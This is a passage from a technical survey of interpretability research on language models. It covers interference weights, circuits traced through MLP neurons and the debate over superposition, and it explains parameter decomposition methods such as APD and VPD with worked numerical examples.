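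The researchers chose this circuit by hand, but they also measured how well a few eigenvectors approximate features in general. In three models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors approximated most features with a correlation above 0.75, measured only on inputs where the feature was active. These results depend heavily on the SAEs that supply the features. When the researchers trained an SAE 16 times as long, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the SAE's reconstruction error hardly changed.

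Like models trained to have few weights, bilinear models need to be built for the purpose. They perform only slightly worse than standard models, at least at the sizes tested. At about 30 million parameters, models with a standard gated layer (SwiGLU) needed 6% less training data to reach the same loss. With equal training time, the losses were 1.336 for SwiGLU and 1.337 for the bilinear layer. Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model, TinyLlama-1.1B, by gradually removing its nonlinearity over 400 million tokens of further training. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept the nonlinearity.

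The more serious limitation is that the analysis still depends partly on data. Researchers must choose a meaningful output direction before they can compute an interaction matrix. In a shallow model, they can use the unembedding. For example, without running a small classifier of handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors to design patterns that made it misread digits. In deeper models, they relied on SAE features, which come from activations.

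The method also covers only one layer at a time. Two bilinear layers in a row compute a fourth-degree polynomial, with weights on combinations of up to four inputs. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes transformers that replace softmax with a product of two linear attention patterns, which makes attention a polynomial too. These models perform comparably to standard ones on language tasks, but a single attention layer is already a polynomial of degree five. A method called TensorLens can also write a standard transformer as one large tensor. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) calls this tensor a global description of the model, in the sense that it covers every layer at once, but the tensor changes with each prompt.

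### Interference weights

In a standard model, the virtual weights between transcoder features could describe the model globally, but many of the largest ones connect features that seem unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, attribute this to superposition. If features share dimensions, the connections between them can't be independent either.

The toy network that stored five features as a pentagon in two dimensions shows how this happens. Suppose the network only has to pass each feature on unchanged. Each feature has a virtual weight of 1 to itself, 0.31 to each of its two neighbours in the pentagon, and −0.81 to each of the other two features. Of the 25 virtual weights, only the five from a feature to itself are useful. The other 20 are *interference weights*, which exist only because five directions can't all be perpendicular in a plane.

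Useful weights can't always be identified by size. They can in the pentagon, where they are also the largest. But when Olah and colleagues trained another toy network to carry out a more complicated circuit with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size.

There are at least two ways to define interference. One compares each weight with the value it would have if every feature had its own dimension, and counts the difference as interference. The other removes one virtual weight at a time and counts it as interference if the loss doesn't rise. Both take too much compute to apply to every weight in a large model. The number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features, and Olah and colleagues worry that large models will need billions of features.

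Interference weights affect a model's output, and some researchers suspect they are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, but they are not fully convinced. They suggest that interference may be the main obstacle to global circuit analysis, and say avoiding it was a major reason for developing attribution graphs, which omit inactive features.

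### Weighting connections by co-activation

A cheap way to filter out interference is to check whether two features are ever active together. Anthropic researchers used two measures of this kind before developing the ones described below. *Expected residual attribution* (ERA) is the average contribution that a source feature i makes to a target feature j while the target is active:

ERA = V_ij × average of (a_i, counted only where a_j > 0)

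V_ij is the virtual weight, and a_i and a_j are the two features' activations. Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so the *target-weighted* version (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

TWERA = V_ij × (average of a_i a_j) / (average of a_j)

Suppose a text has 100 tokens and feature A is active at strength 2 on ten of them. Feature B is active at strength 1 on eight of those ten and nowhere else, and the virtual weight from A to B is 0.5. Then ERA is 0.5 × 16/100 = 0.08, and TWERA is 0.5 × (16/100)/(8/100) = 1. A third feature, C, has a virtual weight of 3 from A but is never active on the same tokens as A, so both of its scores are zero. Both measures therefore rank B above C, even though C has the larger virtual weight.

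When the researchers sorted the connections of a feature for naming games by TWERA, many more of the top connections made sense. But TWERA depends so much on co-activation that some extremely small virtual weights received high scores. Both measures also miss inhibition. If one feature reliably keeps another switched off, the two are never active together, so their connection scores zero even though it matters a great deal.

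Another option is to study only the features active on a narrow task. Among features active on at least ten of 10,000 addition prompts, most connections were interpretable. For example, features for answers ending in 5 received input from features for adding 6 and 9 or 7 and 8. These connections describe addition in general rather than a single sum, but the approach works because the researchers chose the task in advance.

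### A small model with 331 million connections

None of this had shown that a particular large weight in a trained transformer was interference. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson showed this in a one-layer model small enough for compute-heavy measurements. The model has four attention heads, 1,024 neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream and about 2.9 million parameters. It has no layer normalisation, so its virtual weights are exact products of matrices.

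The researchers trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to imitate the MLP layer, and kept its errors as a separate correction that they did not analyse. They then calculated every virtual weight between the model's inputs, features and logits. There are 5,120 possible inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions) and 4,096 logits, which gives six groups of weights:

| Connection | Number of weights |
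|---|---|
| Input to logit | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 million |
| Input to logit, through one of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature, through one of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Input to input, as attention scores in four heads | 104.9 million |

There are about 331 million expanded weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters. They add no new information, because they all come from the same small matrices.

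The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which appears in capitals in the training data. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", although each of the three paths to the logits gives its highest score to a different token: " Mrs" for the direct path from the current token and its position, "ely" for the attention path, and "ATION" for the MLP path. The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

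The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any logit is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. Whenever this weight changes the model's output, it makes the prediction worse. Both ends of the connection are tokens, so a badly trained transcoder can't have caused the large weight.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues use two measures to separate useful weights from interference. *Effectiveness* is the size of a weight's effect on the model's output probabilities, whether good or bad. It estimates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight:

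effectiveness = ½ × average of aᵀFa, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

The vector a lists how much the weight adds to each logit, p contains the output probabilities, and diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal. F is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax function, and aᵀFa is the variance of the entries of a over tokens drawn from p. This is a sensible measure of effect because adding the same amount to every logit gives zero variance and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

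For a weight w that affects only the logit of token j, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p_j (1 − p_j)

where s is the activation of the source. Suppose "IN" has a weight of 2 to "utions", which has a probability of 0.00001, and a weight of 1 to "E", which has a probability of 0.2. (These numbers are only for illustration.) When the current token is "IN", s is 1. The first weight then has an effectiveness of about 0.00002 and the second 0.08, so the smaller weight is 4,000 times as effective.

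*Helpfulness* is the average increase in the model's loss when the weight is removed. A positive value means that the weight improves predictions, and a negative value means that it is harmful. For a weight to a single logit, the change in loss on one token is

log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw, if j is the correct next token

log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))), if it is not

In the same example, removing the weight to "E" raises the loss by about 0.86 when "E" comes next and lowers it by about 0.14 when something else does. If "E" comes next 20% of the time, the weight's helpfulness is about 0.065. The weight to "utions" can only be harmful, because "utions" never comes next.

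As the example also shows, a weight can help on some tokens and hurt on others. Most weights do, so it takes a lot of text to tell whether a weight helps on average. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for all 331 million weights, using about 537 million tokens, but measured helpfulness mainly on samples of weights.

In the real model, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was roughly a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often than "E" does. The other top tokens were also plausible endings in capital letters.

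Some large virtual weights are helpful rather than misleading. For example, the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text were to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Sorting by effectiveness removes only some of the interference. For a feature active on the endings of French and other European words, this sorting moved some irrelevant Arabic-script tokens down the list, but harmful weights remained among the effective ones.

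Effectiveness can also reveal inhibition, which ERA and TWERA miss. One feature is active on newlines in blocks of code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. These weights mattered little, because input from positions also arrives through attention and nearly cancels their effect. The most effective weights included negative ones from spaces and other whitespace. Attention gives the feature similar input at newlines and other whitespace tokens, and the negative weights keep it from activating on whitespace that isn't a newline.

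Across a sample of 1,111 weights from all six groups, the most effective weights were always helpful. In each group, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights included both helpful and harmful ones, so a researcher can trust the very top of the ranking but not the middle.

### How many weights remain

If most of the 331 million weights were interference, removing them might leave a model simple enough to read. Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights first and measured the loss on new text, where the intact model's loss was 3.38 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms):

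| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

This worked far better than removing the smallest weights first. But even in the last row, about 17 times as many weights remain as the original model had parameters. Keeping only 1% of the weights, which is close to the original number of parameters, made the model perform much worse.

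A better ranking probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Many of those averages were too close to zero to be sure of the sign, but the share of weights that were clearly helpful was still in the tens of percent, which means tens of millions of useful weights in a one-layer model. The total effect of the helpful weights on the loss was about 13 times as large as that of the harmful ones.

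The number is smaller if we accept losing some useful weights. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. The 2.4% is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original number of parameters, which might be acceptable if every one were easy to interpret. But these estimates come from removing one weight at a time, and removing millions together could have quite different effects.

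Turner and colleagues conclude that a better *basis*, meaning a better choice of units to connect, would help more than a better filter. The same computation can need many connections in one basis and few in another. If any of 100 tokens that end a word can be followed by any of 100 tokens that begin one, connecting the tokens directly takes 10,000 weights, but connecting them through one intermediate unit for "a word has just ended" takes 200. The virtual weights in the study connect individual tokens, so they can't represent such a rule compactly.

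The study doesn't prove that a basis like this exists for the whole model. Its transcoder had some polysemantic features, and its attention heads probably had several roles each, so the basis could be improved. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, and a fully trained model might have a different share of useful weights. Neither measure scales well to the largest models, but both can test any proposed basis on small ones. In a good basis, researchers should be able to discard the vast majority of weights with little effect on the loss.

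## Neurons as the units of a circuit

Some researchers looking for a better basis have returned to the MLP neurons that every transformer already has. Using neurons requires no transcoder, so the graph needs no error nodes to account for a transcoder's mistakes. Most circuit researchers had given up on neurons by about 2023, but several studies from 2026 argue that they gave up too early.

### Why the field left neurons

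*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists three observations that led researchers away from neurons. The best known is that many neurons are polysemantic. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in a one-layer model that responded to academic citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. Researchers also saw representations change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate a neuron in layer 5 to one in layer 20. And some computations, such as recalling a fact, seemed to involve many neurons at once. Superposition could explain much of this, and SAEs and transcoders offered a way around it.

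Arora and colleagues think neurons were never properly tested as units of a circuit. Studies that introduced a new kind of learned feature rarely reported what the same tracing method would find if it used neurons instead. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, compared their CLT only with neurons they had selected by activation strength.

### Positive and negative activations

The neurons in most current models are also different from the ones in early studies. They have two read vectors, and the usual design, SwiGLU, combines them like this:

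activation = SiLU(gate vector · x) × (second read vector · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

SiLU(z) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. In between it dips slightly below zero. Four made-up cases show the effect on the neuron:

| Gate vector · x | Second read vector · x | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
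| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

When the gate is open, as in the first two rows, the activation is large and has the same sign as the second dot product. In the first row the neuron adds 5.72 times its write vector w to the residual stream, and in the second it subtracts the same amount. The two cases have opposite effects on later layers. They also tend to occur on different texts, because the stream points along the second read vector in the first case and against it in the second.

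A researcher who ranks texts by the size of the activation and ignores its sign will therefore see two sets of texts mixed, and may well call the neuron polysemantic. One who looks only at positive activations will miss half of what the neuron does. Recent studies avoid both mistakes by treating each neuron as two units, one for each sign. Some researchers call these units the neuron's *poles*. Arora and colleagues include the sign in the unit's name, so L19/N2520− is the negative side of neuron 2520 in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It responds to Washington, D.C.

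### Tracing a circuit through neurons

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues compared circuits of neurons with circuits of SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers", the model should prefer "like" to "likes", and after "The athlete that the manager" it should prefer "likes". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of prompts to find a circuit and 40 others to test it.

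They ranked units by estimated effect on the difference between the two verbs' logits and kept the highest-ranked ones as the circuit. They then tested the circuit by mean ablation. Ablating everything outside the circuit should preserve the logit difference, and ablating the circuit itself should destroy it.

One of two choices that mattered a great deal was which numbers to count as neurons. An MLP layer in this model has 14,336 neuron activations, which the write vectors combine into an output with 4,096 components. Earlier comparisons used the output components, which, like the axes of the residual stream, have no particular reason to line up with features. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output components.

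The other choice was how to estimate each unit's effect. With integrated gradients, which took ten backward passes, neuron circuits still needed somewhat more units than SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which needs only one backward pass. Like attribution graphs, RelP freezes the attention weights and the normalisation factor. It also freezes the factor 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) inside SiLU, which leaves one nonlinear step, the multiplication inside each gated neuron.

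Ordinary gradients count a product twice. If the two factors are 3 and 2, the activation is 6. Multiplying each factor by its own gradient gives 3 × 2 = 6 for one and 2 × 3 = 6 for the other, a total of 12. RelP halves both, so the shares add up to 6 again. The estimated effect of a neuron is then

effect ≈ (activation on original prompt − activation on contrasting prompt) × gradient in the simplified model

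The researchers used the simplified model only to rank the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results in both directions, and SAE circuits no longer had an advantage. Neurons also did well when the researchers ranked them without contrasting prompts, which matters because most interesting behaviours don't come with a matching pair of sentences.

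The connections were less compact. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to preserve more than 80% of the logit difference, which is too many to read by hand.

These results show that neurons can match SAE features on a narrow grammatical contrast, but they don't settle the comparison with transcoders. The closest evidence is a repeat of the Dallas experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers used RelP to find 257 neurons with a large effect on the top five logits for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those Lindsey and colleagues had found with a CLT in a different model.

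Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. The researchers then scaled a single "say a capital" neuron between zero and twice its normal activation on 50 questions of the same type. On most of them, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

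That is a large effect for one unit out of 459,000. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their readable descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show how readable the other 234 are. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### One main job

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata makes the much broader claim that most neurons in modern models are legible. Cammarata works at Goodfire and co-wrote *Zoom In*, which did much to popularise the idea that neurons are polysemantic. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles do one main job, though many of these also have minor offshoots connected to it. About 7% do two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. By comparison, the median neuron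 in Anthropic's one-layer model of 2023 scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

"One main job" is a looser standard than "one meaning". A neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, so the number of jobs it has depends on how weak an activation one counts. The same neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs until Cammarata noticed that it was often predicting the word "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. The count also depends on whether one treats similar idioms in two languages as one thing or two. Cammarata regards the 90% figure as a rough estimate and thinks it matters more why things share a neuron.

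The essay's answer to that question is *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron starts with one job and, during training, develops related jobs from those it already has. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think they were unrelated.

Other researchers were divided. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, includes several doubts. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly. Cammarata agreed that some readers had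 taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

### Modes and descriptions

In the essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small MLPs, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In this model, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total per layer. When the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations among these neurons on each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

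They then studied what a neuron does when it is strongly active, tracing which earlier neurons caused each activation and which later neurons it affected. They called each trace a *subcircuit* and grouped similar subcircuits into *modes*. Two texts that look different can therefore belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. An exception is a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare "Tornado" mode.

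An AI agent wrote a short description of each neuron after running experiments on it, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

- **Detection.** A second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token. When these predictions replaced the real activations, they undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be undone.
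- **Synthesis.** A model used the description to write new text for the neuron. The text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation is the most demanding of these tests. Detection against random text is fairly easy, since even a description as vague as "places in the American West" would probably pick out passages about Colorado. Synthesis shows that a description names something that excites the neuron, but it can't rule out causes the description omits.

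The simulation result also applies only to strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues define as those above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd. They argue that most of a neuron's influence on later layers comes from these activations, and the experiment with 320 neurons supports this claim. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### Reading a neuron by what it writes

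A neuron that responds to a wide mixture of texts may still have the same effect on all of them. In their study for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap therefore looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them.

One example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention "John". The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds its write vector w in reverse, as −w, and reading w without checking the sign would get its role backwards.

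Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to translate write vectors into words. It starts from Jacobians, matrices that list how much a small change in each component of one vector changes each component of another. The J-lens averages these matrices over many token positions to produce one linear map for each layer (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Applying the map to a write vector shows which words the vector tends to promote.

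Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also addressed the other two reasons for leaving neurons. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. An explanation of how the model recalls a fact may therefore be long, but its parts are readable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) then use neurons as detectors and auditing tools.

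The 1% figure depends on the J-lens, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average. They have developed an improved version. The figure also describes only a neuron's output. To explain how two such different contexts activate the "John" neuron, a circuit still has to include earlier layers.

### How many neurons a token needs

Goodfire's sparsity result comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters to find out how the result changes with size. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than the number of neurons, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

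Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed on each token was about 20 times as high. The number rose in all four families of dense models, which are models without experts:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
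|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers differ so much from the 200 neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuits because the two studies measured different things. A circuit for subject-verb agreement only has to account for the difference between two verb forms, and the other neurons are held at their average activations, which preserve whatever the test sentences have in common. The 286,000 neurons have to reproduce the model's predictions on general text, with every other neuron set to zero. A researcher with a narrow question can still expect a small circuit, but explaining everything a model does on one token involves more neurons as models grow.

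The study also qualifies the result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Goodfire tested. Each layer has a *shared expert* that processes every token, in addition to the experts that the router picks, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Their method kept 7.8% of the active neurons in the chosen experts, but it keeps about 18% once the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed for the same loss to 12%.

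Neurons in experts may also seem more selective than they are because the router has already sorted the tokens. If a router sent mainly chemistry texts to one expert, any neuron in it would appear to specialise in chemistry. To check for this, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token and where nobody has yet run the check.

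Average loss is an imperfect measure. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* suggests that destroying 95% of GPT-4's circuits might not change its output much, because the remaining 5% could be enough for many of the most common predictions. If so, the same change in output would hide far more damage in a large model than in a small one. A 2.9% rise in loss could then conceal damage to many rarely used abilities, and large models could need more neurons than the table suggests. There could also be a bias in the other direction, because larger models start from a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute amount and the test is stricter for them.

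The study counts neurons but doesn't test whether people can interpret them, so despite its title, it doesn't contradict the claim that neurons have one main job. A model could need 286,000 neurons on each token even if every one had a clear role. The same group plans a labelling study to test the 90% estimate directly.

### Which texts the neurons were read on

All these descriptions depend on the texts that researchers ran through the model. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the same issue about Goodfire's results. Descriptions that work on familiar text may help little in predicting what a model will do on unfamiliar text.

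The post says the methods should be tried on text such as gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, and *glitch tokens*, which are rare tokens that make a model behave strangely. They should also be tried on text with a pattern that the model can only learn from the prompt itself, such as a series of observations from a randomly generated environment. The post also proposes, as a simple standard, that an explanation of a model's behaviour should be more informative than reading the prompt.

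Goodfire's synthesis test partly answers this objection. The agent used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a very large collection, so the descriptions do predict something beyond the data. But a search guided by the descriptions is unlikely to find the worrying case, in which a neuron fires on a jailbreak for a reason its description doesn't cover.

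### The dispute over superposition

Cammarata's essay also rejects superposition as the cause of polysemantic neurons. But whether neurons are readable is a separate question from whether models use superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, for example if features are perpendicular to one another but don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores one feature in the direction (1, 1) and another in the direction (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so the features don't overlap, but both neurons respond to both features.

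The success of SAEs doesn't prove superposition. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and dictionary methods such as SAEs can find interpretable features even without it.

Cammarata's most direct evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers first described the phenomenon. *Zoom In* presented a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread across dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that nothing in the later layers uses that combination. On this account, the famous neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape they share.

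When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In the smaller versions, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific kinds, whereas the superposition hypothesis would lead one to expect neurons in small networks to combine unrelated things. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) also mentions the essay's finding that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mostly found copies of existing neurons.

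This is good evidence about one family of image classifiers. A language model has to handle many more rare concepts, and Elhage and colleagues' toy networks began to overlap their features when those features were rare. The evidence for language models is less direct. If nearly every neuron has a single function when it is strongly active, an MLP layer can't be packing many unrelated features into each neuron's strong activations, but features could still be spread thinly over many weak activations. Loss rose only slightly when Goodfire removed the weak activations, which suggests that they matter little for ordinary predictions. This is weak evidence about rare features, however, because they hardly affect the average loss.

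Shone and Dunlap's result has a similar limit. A neuron that rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once is not polysemantic in its output. But a model could store a feature as a combination of neurons, and looking at neurons one at a time would not reveal that feature.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two sides, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream of a model near its full capacity but not in its MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that the stream needs compression much more, and that superposition in both places would create too much interference, which the model probably couldn't correct efficiently. Linsefors also notes that Braun and colleagues, who used a method called VPD to split up a model's weights, found fewer active parts in MLP layers than there are neurons.

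Readable neurons would fit well with this view, but they would not eliminate interference weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their write vectors would overlap even if each neuron had only one function.

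## Splitting the weights into parts: parameter decomposition

A model's computations may not correspond to individual neurons, because one computation can use many neurons, several attention heads or more than one layer. *Parameter decomposition* instead looks for units in a trained model's weights. It splits the weights into a sum of simple parts and learns which parts the model needs on each input. Any combination of the parts is still a set of weights for the original architecture, so the method keeps the same kind of computation, whereas a transcoder substitutes a different kind.

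### Rank-one pieces

A weight matrix W turns one vector into another. The simplest such matrix has *rank one*, which means that it is the product of a write vector U and a read vector V:

(U Vᵀ) x = (V · x) U

This is what an MLP neuron computes, apart from the nonlinearity. Parameter decomposition writes W as a sum of such pieces, which researchers call *subcomponents*:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + … + Δ

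Here Δ is whatever the pieces leave over.

A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways. The standard method, singular value decomposition, never gives more pieces than the rank of the matrix, which is too few when features share dimensions. The toy network that stores five features as a pentagon has a matrix with two rows and five columns, so its rank is 2. But each feature uses only its own column, so the natural split has five pieces, each containing one column of the matrix and zeros elsewhere. When only the third feature is active, deleting the other four pieces doesn't change the result.

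We can see the right split in the pentagon example by looking at the matrix, but finding it in a language model requires a training procedure.

### Four requirements and five losses

The most developed version of the method is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Braun and colleagues used to split up a small language model. They require the pieces to be:

- *parameter-faithful*, so that they add up to the original weights
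- *minimal*, so that the model needs as few of them as possible on any one input
- *mechanistically faithful*, so that one can remove the unneeded pieces in any combination without changing the output
- *simple*, so that each piece involves as little machinery as possible.

The remainder Δ guarantees that the sum is exact, but it could hide a great deal. A first loss term therefore keeps it small, where N is the number of weights:

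remainder loss = (1/N) × sum of the squared entries of Δ

Minimality requires a measure of need. Each piece c has a *causal importance* g_c between 0 and 1 at every token position. A value of 0 means that one can remove the piece, wholly or partly, without affecting the output, and a value of 1 means that one can't remove any of it. Measuring this directly would take far too many ablations, so a second network learns to predict the values from the model's activations. The second loss term pushes them down:

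importance loss = average over tokens of (sum over pieces of g_c^p)

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the sum closer to a count of the pieces with nonzero importance.

To enforce mechanistic faithfulness, VPD multiplies every piece by a *mask* and runs the model with the altered weights:

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) × r_c, with r_c anywhere between 0 and 1

reconstruction loss = KL divergence between the original output and the output with weights m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + m₂U₂V₂ᵀ + …

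A piece with importance 1 always keeps its full strength. A piece with importance 0 can have any strength from nothing to full, and one with importance 0.95 can lose at most 5%. The remainder Δ also has a mask, and its importance is always 0. Nobody can test every possible set of r values, so VPD uses two reconstruction losses. For one it draws the r values at random, and for the other it searches for the values that make the reconstruction worst, which is called *adversarial* ablation.

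Removing all the unneeded pieces at once would be a much weaker test. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix that passes its input on unchanged can be split into two pieces, one for each coordinate, and most inputs need both. A decomposition could exploit this weaker test by adding a third piece that reads and writes the diagonal direction d = (1, 1)/√2, and putting the negative of that piece in Δ so that everything still sums to the original matrix. On the input d, the third piece alone gives the correct output, so the model seems to need one piece instead of two. But removing only Δ gives 2d, twice the correct output. A decomposition that added a separate piece for every text in the training data would fail in the same way.

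The strict test also lets researchers combine explanations of single texts, which is necessary to explain the model as a whole. If one set of pieces accounts for the output on one text and a different set accounts for the output on another, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

Having rank one goes a long way towards making a piece simple, but not all the way. Two unrelated pieces that share a read vector or a write vector add up to a matrix that still has rank one, and merging them doesn't raise the importance loss. VPD therefore has a fifth term, which charges more for pieces that the model needs often:

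frequency loss = average over tokens of (sum over pieces of g_c^p × log₂(1 + s_c))

where s_c is the sum of g_c^p over all the tokens in the batch. Suppose a merged piece has importance 1 on six tokens. Before averaging, it costs 6 × log₂ 7 ≈ 16.8. Two separate pieces with importance 1 on three tokens each cost 2 × 3 × log₂ 4 = 12, so it pays to split them.

The total loss is a weighted sum of the five terms. Braun and colleagues are not confident that these are the best choices, particularly the measure of simplicity, which has no general definition.

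### What failed along the way

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the idea as attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025), more than a year before VPD. They reasoned that if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, some direction in the space of all its weights must contain that fact, even if the weights involved are spread over several layers. One should then be able to delete everything along that direction on inputs that don't call for the fact.

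Each component in attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) was a full set of weights, as large as the network. For every input, the method used gradients to estimate each component's importance, kept the k highest-scoring components, and trained their sum to reproduce the network's output. It also penalised components that had a high rank or covered many layers.

APD worked on three toy networks. One of them computes 100 functions, each of the form x + ReLU(x), with only 50 neurons, and APD found a component for each function. But the method had several problems:

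- *Size.* For a model with 28 million weights, 10,000 components would contain 280 billion numbers.
- *The choice of k.* APD was very sensitive to how many components it kept, and nobody knows the right number in advance for a real model.
- *Gradients.* They are often a poor guide to what an ablation would do, so the method could train the wrong components.
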